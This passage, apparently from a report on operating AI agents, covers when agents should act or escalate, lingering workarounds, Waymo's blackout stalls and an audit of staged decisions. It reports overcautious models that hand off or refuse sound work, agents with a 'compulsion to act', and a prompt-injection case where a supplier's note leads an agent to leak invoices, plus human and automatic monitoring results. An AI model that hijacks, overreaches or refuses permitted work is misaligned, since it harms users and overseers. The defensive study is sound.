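No study appears to have counted how often agents leave a first stage's blocks, copies or workarounds in place. The nearest evidence concerns flaws in code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,600 changes by AI coding tools in 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic code checkers on each file before and after the change, and then on the project's latest version. They found 484,366 new problems, and 22.7 percent of those they tracked remained in the latest version.

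In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program failed with an error, which a maintainer fixed more than three weeks later.

Most of the problems, about 89 percent, were much milder "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Nobody had promised to remove them, and some of the changes were so recent that developers had had little time to clean up. The 22.7 percent shows that people leave many known kinds of flaw in place, but it is not an estimate of how many temporary measures become permanent.

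In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 49.6 percent of practitioners reported temporary workarounds in problematic AI-generated code. One said that a prompt with requirements but no design guidance would lead to a quick temporary solution. Another described submitting AI-written code without review because of a deadline. These accounts suggest that some workarounds are never labelled as temporary at the start, so nobody knows to remove them. An operator can reduce this problem by letting an agent install temporary measures only through a tool that adds them to the removal list. If the owner misses the removal date, the system should alert the overseer.

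### Agents that stop when they should act

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested when eight models would carry out their own decision and when they would hand it to a person. The tasks included predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking and whether a lender would approve a loan. If the agent's estimate of its own accuracy is sound, it should act when its chance of being right is above

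1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake)

If asking loses one unit and a mistake loses four, the threshold for acting without asking is a 75 percent chance of being right. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time loses an average of 0.4 units per decision by acting, so always asking would waste 0.6 units per decision.

The models' actual thresholds varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini were more likely to act than ask once they were about 54 percent accurate, while GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick needed more than 90 percent accuracy. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted threshold was above 100 percent, which implies they would hand over most decisions even if they were always right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

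The researchers corrected much of this. When they told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, and gave it more time to reason, the share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. Further training on worked examples brought Qwen3.5-9B to essentially 100 percent, even on film recommendations, which the training left out.

But the prompts in that test stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. When the prompts left out that figure, the trained Qwen model made one up, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Training had taught the model to apply the rule, but the operator would still have to measure the agent's accuracy. All eight models are also small or old by current standards, so an operator should test the model in use.

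Many agents have the opposite fault. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and describes a strong "compulsion to act". Explicit instructions about when to quit reduced it. The same instructions may make a cautious model refuse sound work, as with Claude Opus 4.7 in the AGENTABSTAIN tests, so an operator should find out which way a model errs before trying to correct it.

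### When the pause does the damage

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to the congestion.

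*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some of the cars were blocking one another. Staff might have had to move one car before another could leave, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

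Asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. It failed here because one event triggered the same request across the whole fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 600 requests an hour and usually receive 100, but receive 900 in a blackout. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front of the queue. T in the decision rule therefore depends on how many other agents are waiting for the same people, not just on the decision at hand.

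Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It also began giving cars information about power outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. A car can wait for hours without doing much harm if it is parked, but not if it is stopped in a junction. An AI agent also needs a safe point at which to pause. If it pauses halfway through updating a customer's order, the warehouse may ship the wrong goods, so it should either finish the update or undo it before asking for help.

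This was one incident, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the scale of the outage and the failed signals. No study appears to have measured how much harm builds up while deployed software agents wait for approval.

### Safe steps with an unsafe result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each request looks harmless. A user asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it could still delete. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file discloses the data the user wanted to keep private.

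They showed such requests to 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Four groups of 20 people saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
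| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log ranged from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Reviewers would probably do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and they have less reason to stay alert.

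Software can also check the chain. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that, like Cordon, tracks where data came from. When the monitor automatically blocked suspicious actions, the share of one agent's test runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

The invoice example ends with an action that is irreversible by itself, but a series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result, as when the Gemini agent moved files one by one to a folder that didn't exist. For example, an agent might free disk space by having the shop keep backups for one day instead of 30, a setting that anyone can change back. It might then delete an old table, which staff could restore from yesterday's backup. A day later, that backup would expire and the table would be permanently lost. No experiment appears to have tested agents on sequences like this. A sensible precaution is to check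 again which earlier actions would become permanent whenever an agent changes a backup or a permission.

### An audit with five measures

The Western Trauma Association suggests that hospitals review whether damage control was appropriate as part of routine quality improvement. An organisation using agents could do the same with five measures: the share of decisions staged, the share of those in which the pause changed the final action, the hours each decision was held, the number of temporary measures still open past their deadline, and the harm that occurred during the hold. It should record these separately for each reason for staging, because the weak case for planned second looks was not visible in the six trauma centres' overall figure of 78 percent.

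Suppose a company's agents make 500 irreversible database changes in three months and stage 100 of them, or 20 percent. Suppose also that each hour of holding costs $2,000 in lost orders.

| Measure | Conflicting records | Failed tool | No listed sign | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions staged | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Pause changed the final action | 9 (30%) | 3 (15%) | 1 (2%) | 13 (13%) |
| Hours held | 90 | 40 | 100 | 230 |
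| Temporary measures past their date | 2 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| Harm during holding | $180,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 | $460,000 |

If the changed actions avoided an average loss of $50,000 each, staging saved $650,000 and cost $460,000, leaving the company $190,000 ahead. But the agents staged half of the cases on their own judgement, without any listed sign, and those holds saved $50,000 and cost $200,000. Without them, the company would have been $340,000 ahead. They also account for nine of the 12 overdue temporary measures.

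The company shouldn't abolish those holds yet. They cost an average of $4,000 each and would break even if 8 percent of them changed the final action. One of the 50 did, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. If the next quarter produced the same result, the total would be two in 100 and the upper limit would fall to about 7 percent, below the break-even rate. The company could then reasonably tell the agents to stage less.

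A reviewer who changes an action may have stopped a sound repair, so someone should check a sample of the changes later, when the right answer is clearer. The measure also leaves out the benefit of waiting for a system to recover or for staff to test a backup. Those holds can be worthwhile even if the final action stays the same, as it does for a patient whose torn liver needs packing.

The audit should also include some of the 400 changes that the agents made without staging. If reviewers examined 100 of them and found three that the agents should have staged, they would expect about 12 among all 400. An audit that looked only at the pauses would miss all of these, and would always push the company towards staging less.

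When reviewers can't agree on whether to stage a low-stakes change, the company could decide at random, then compare the losses from staged and unstaged changes after a few months. Surgeons in Houston took a similar approach. The review there found that it was unclear whether to stage surgery for about 21 percent of patients who needed emergency abdominal operations, and the surgeons then enrolled such patients in a randomised trial.
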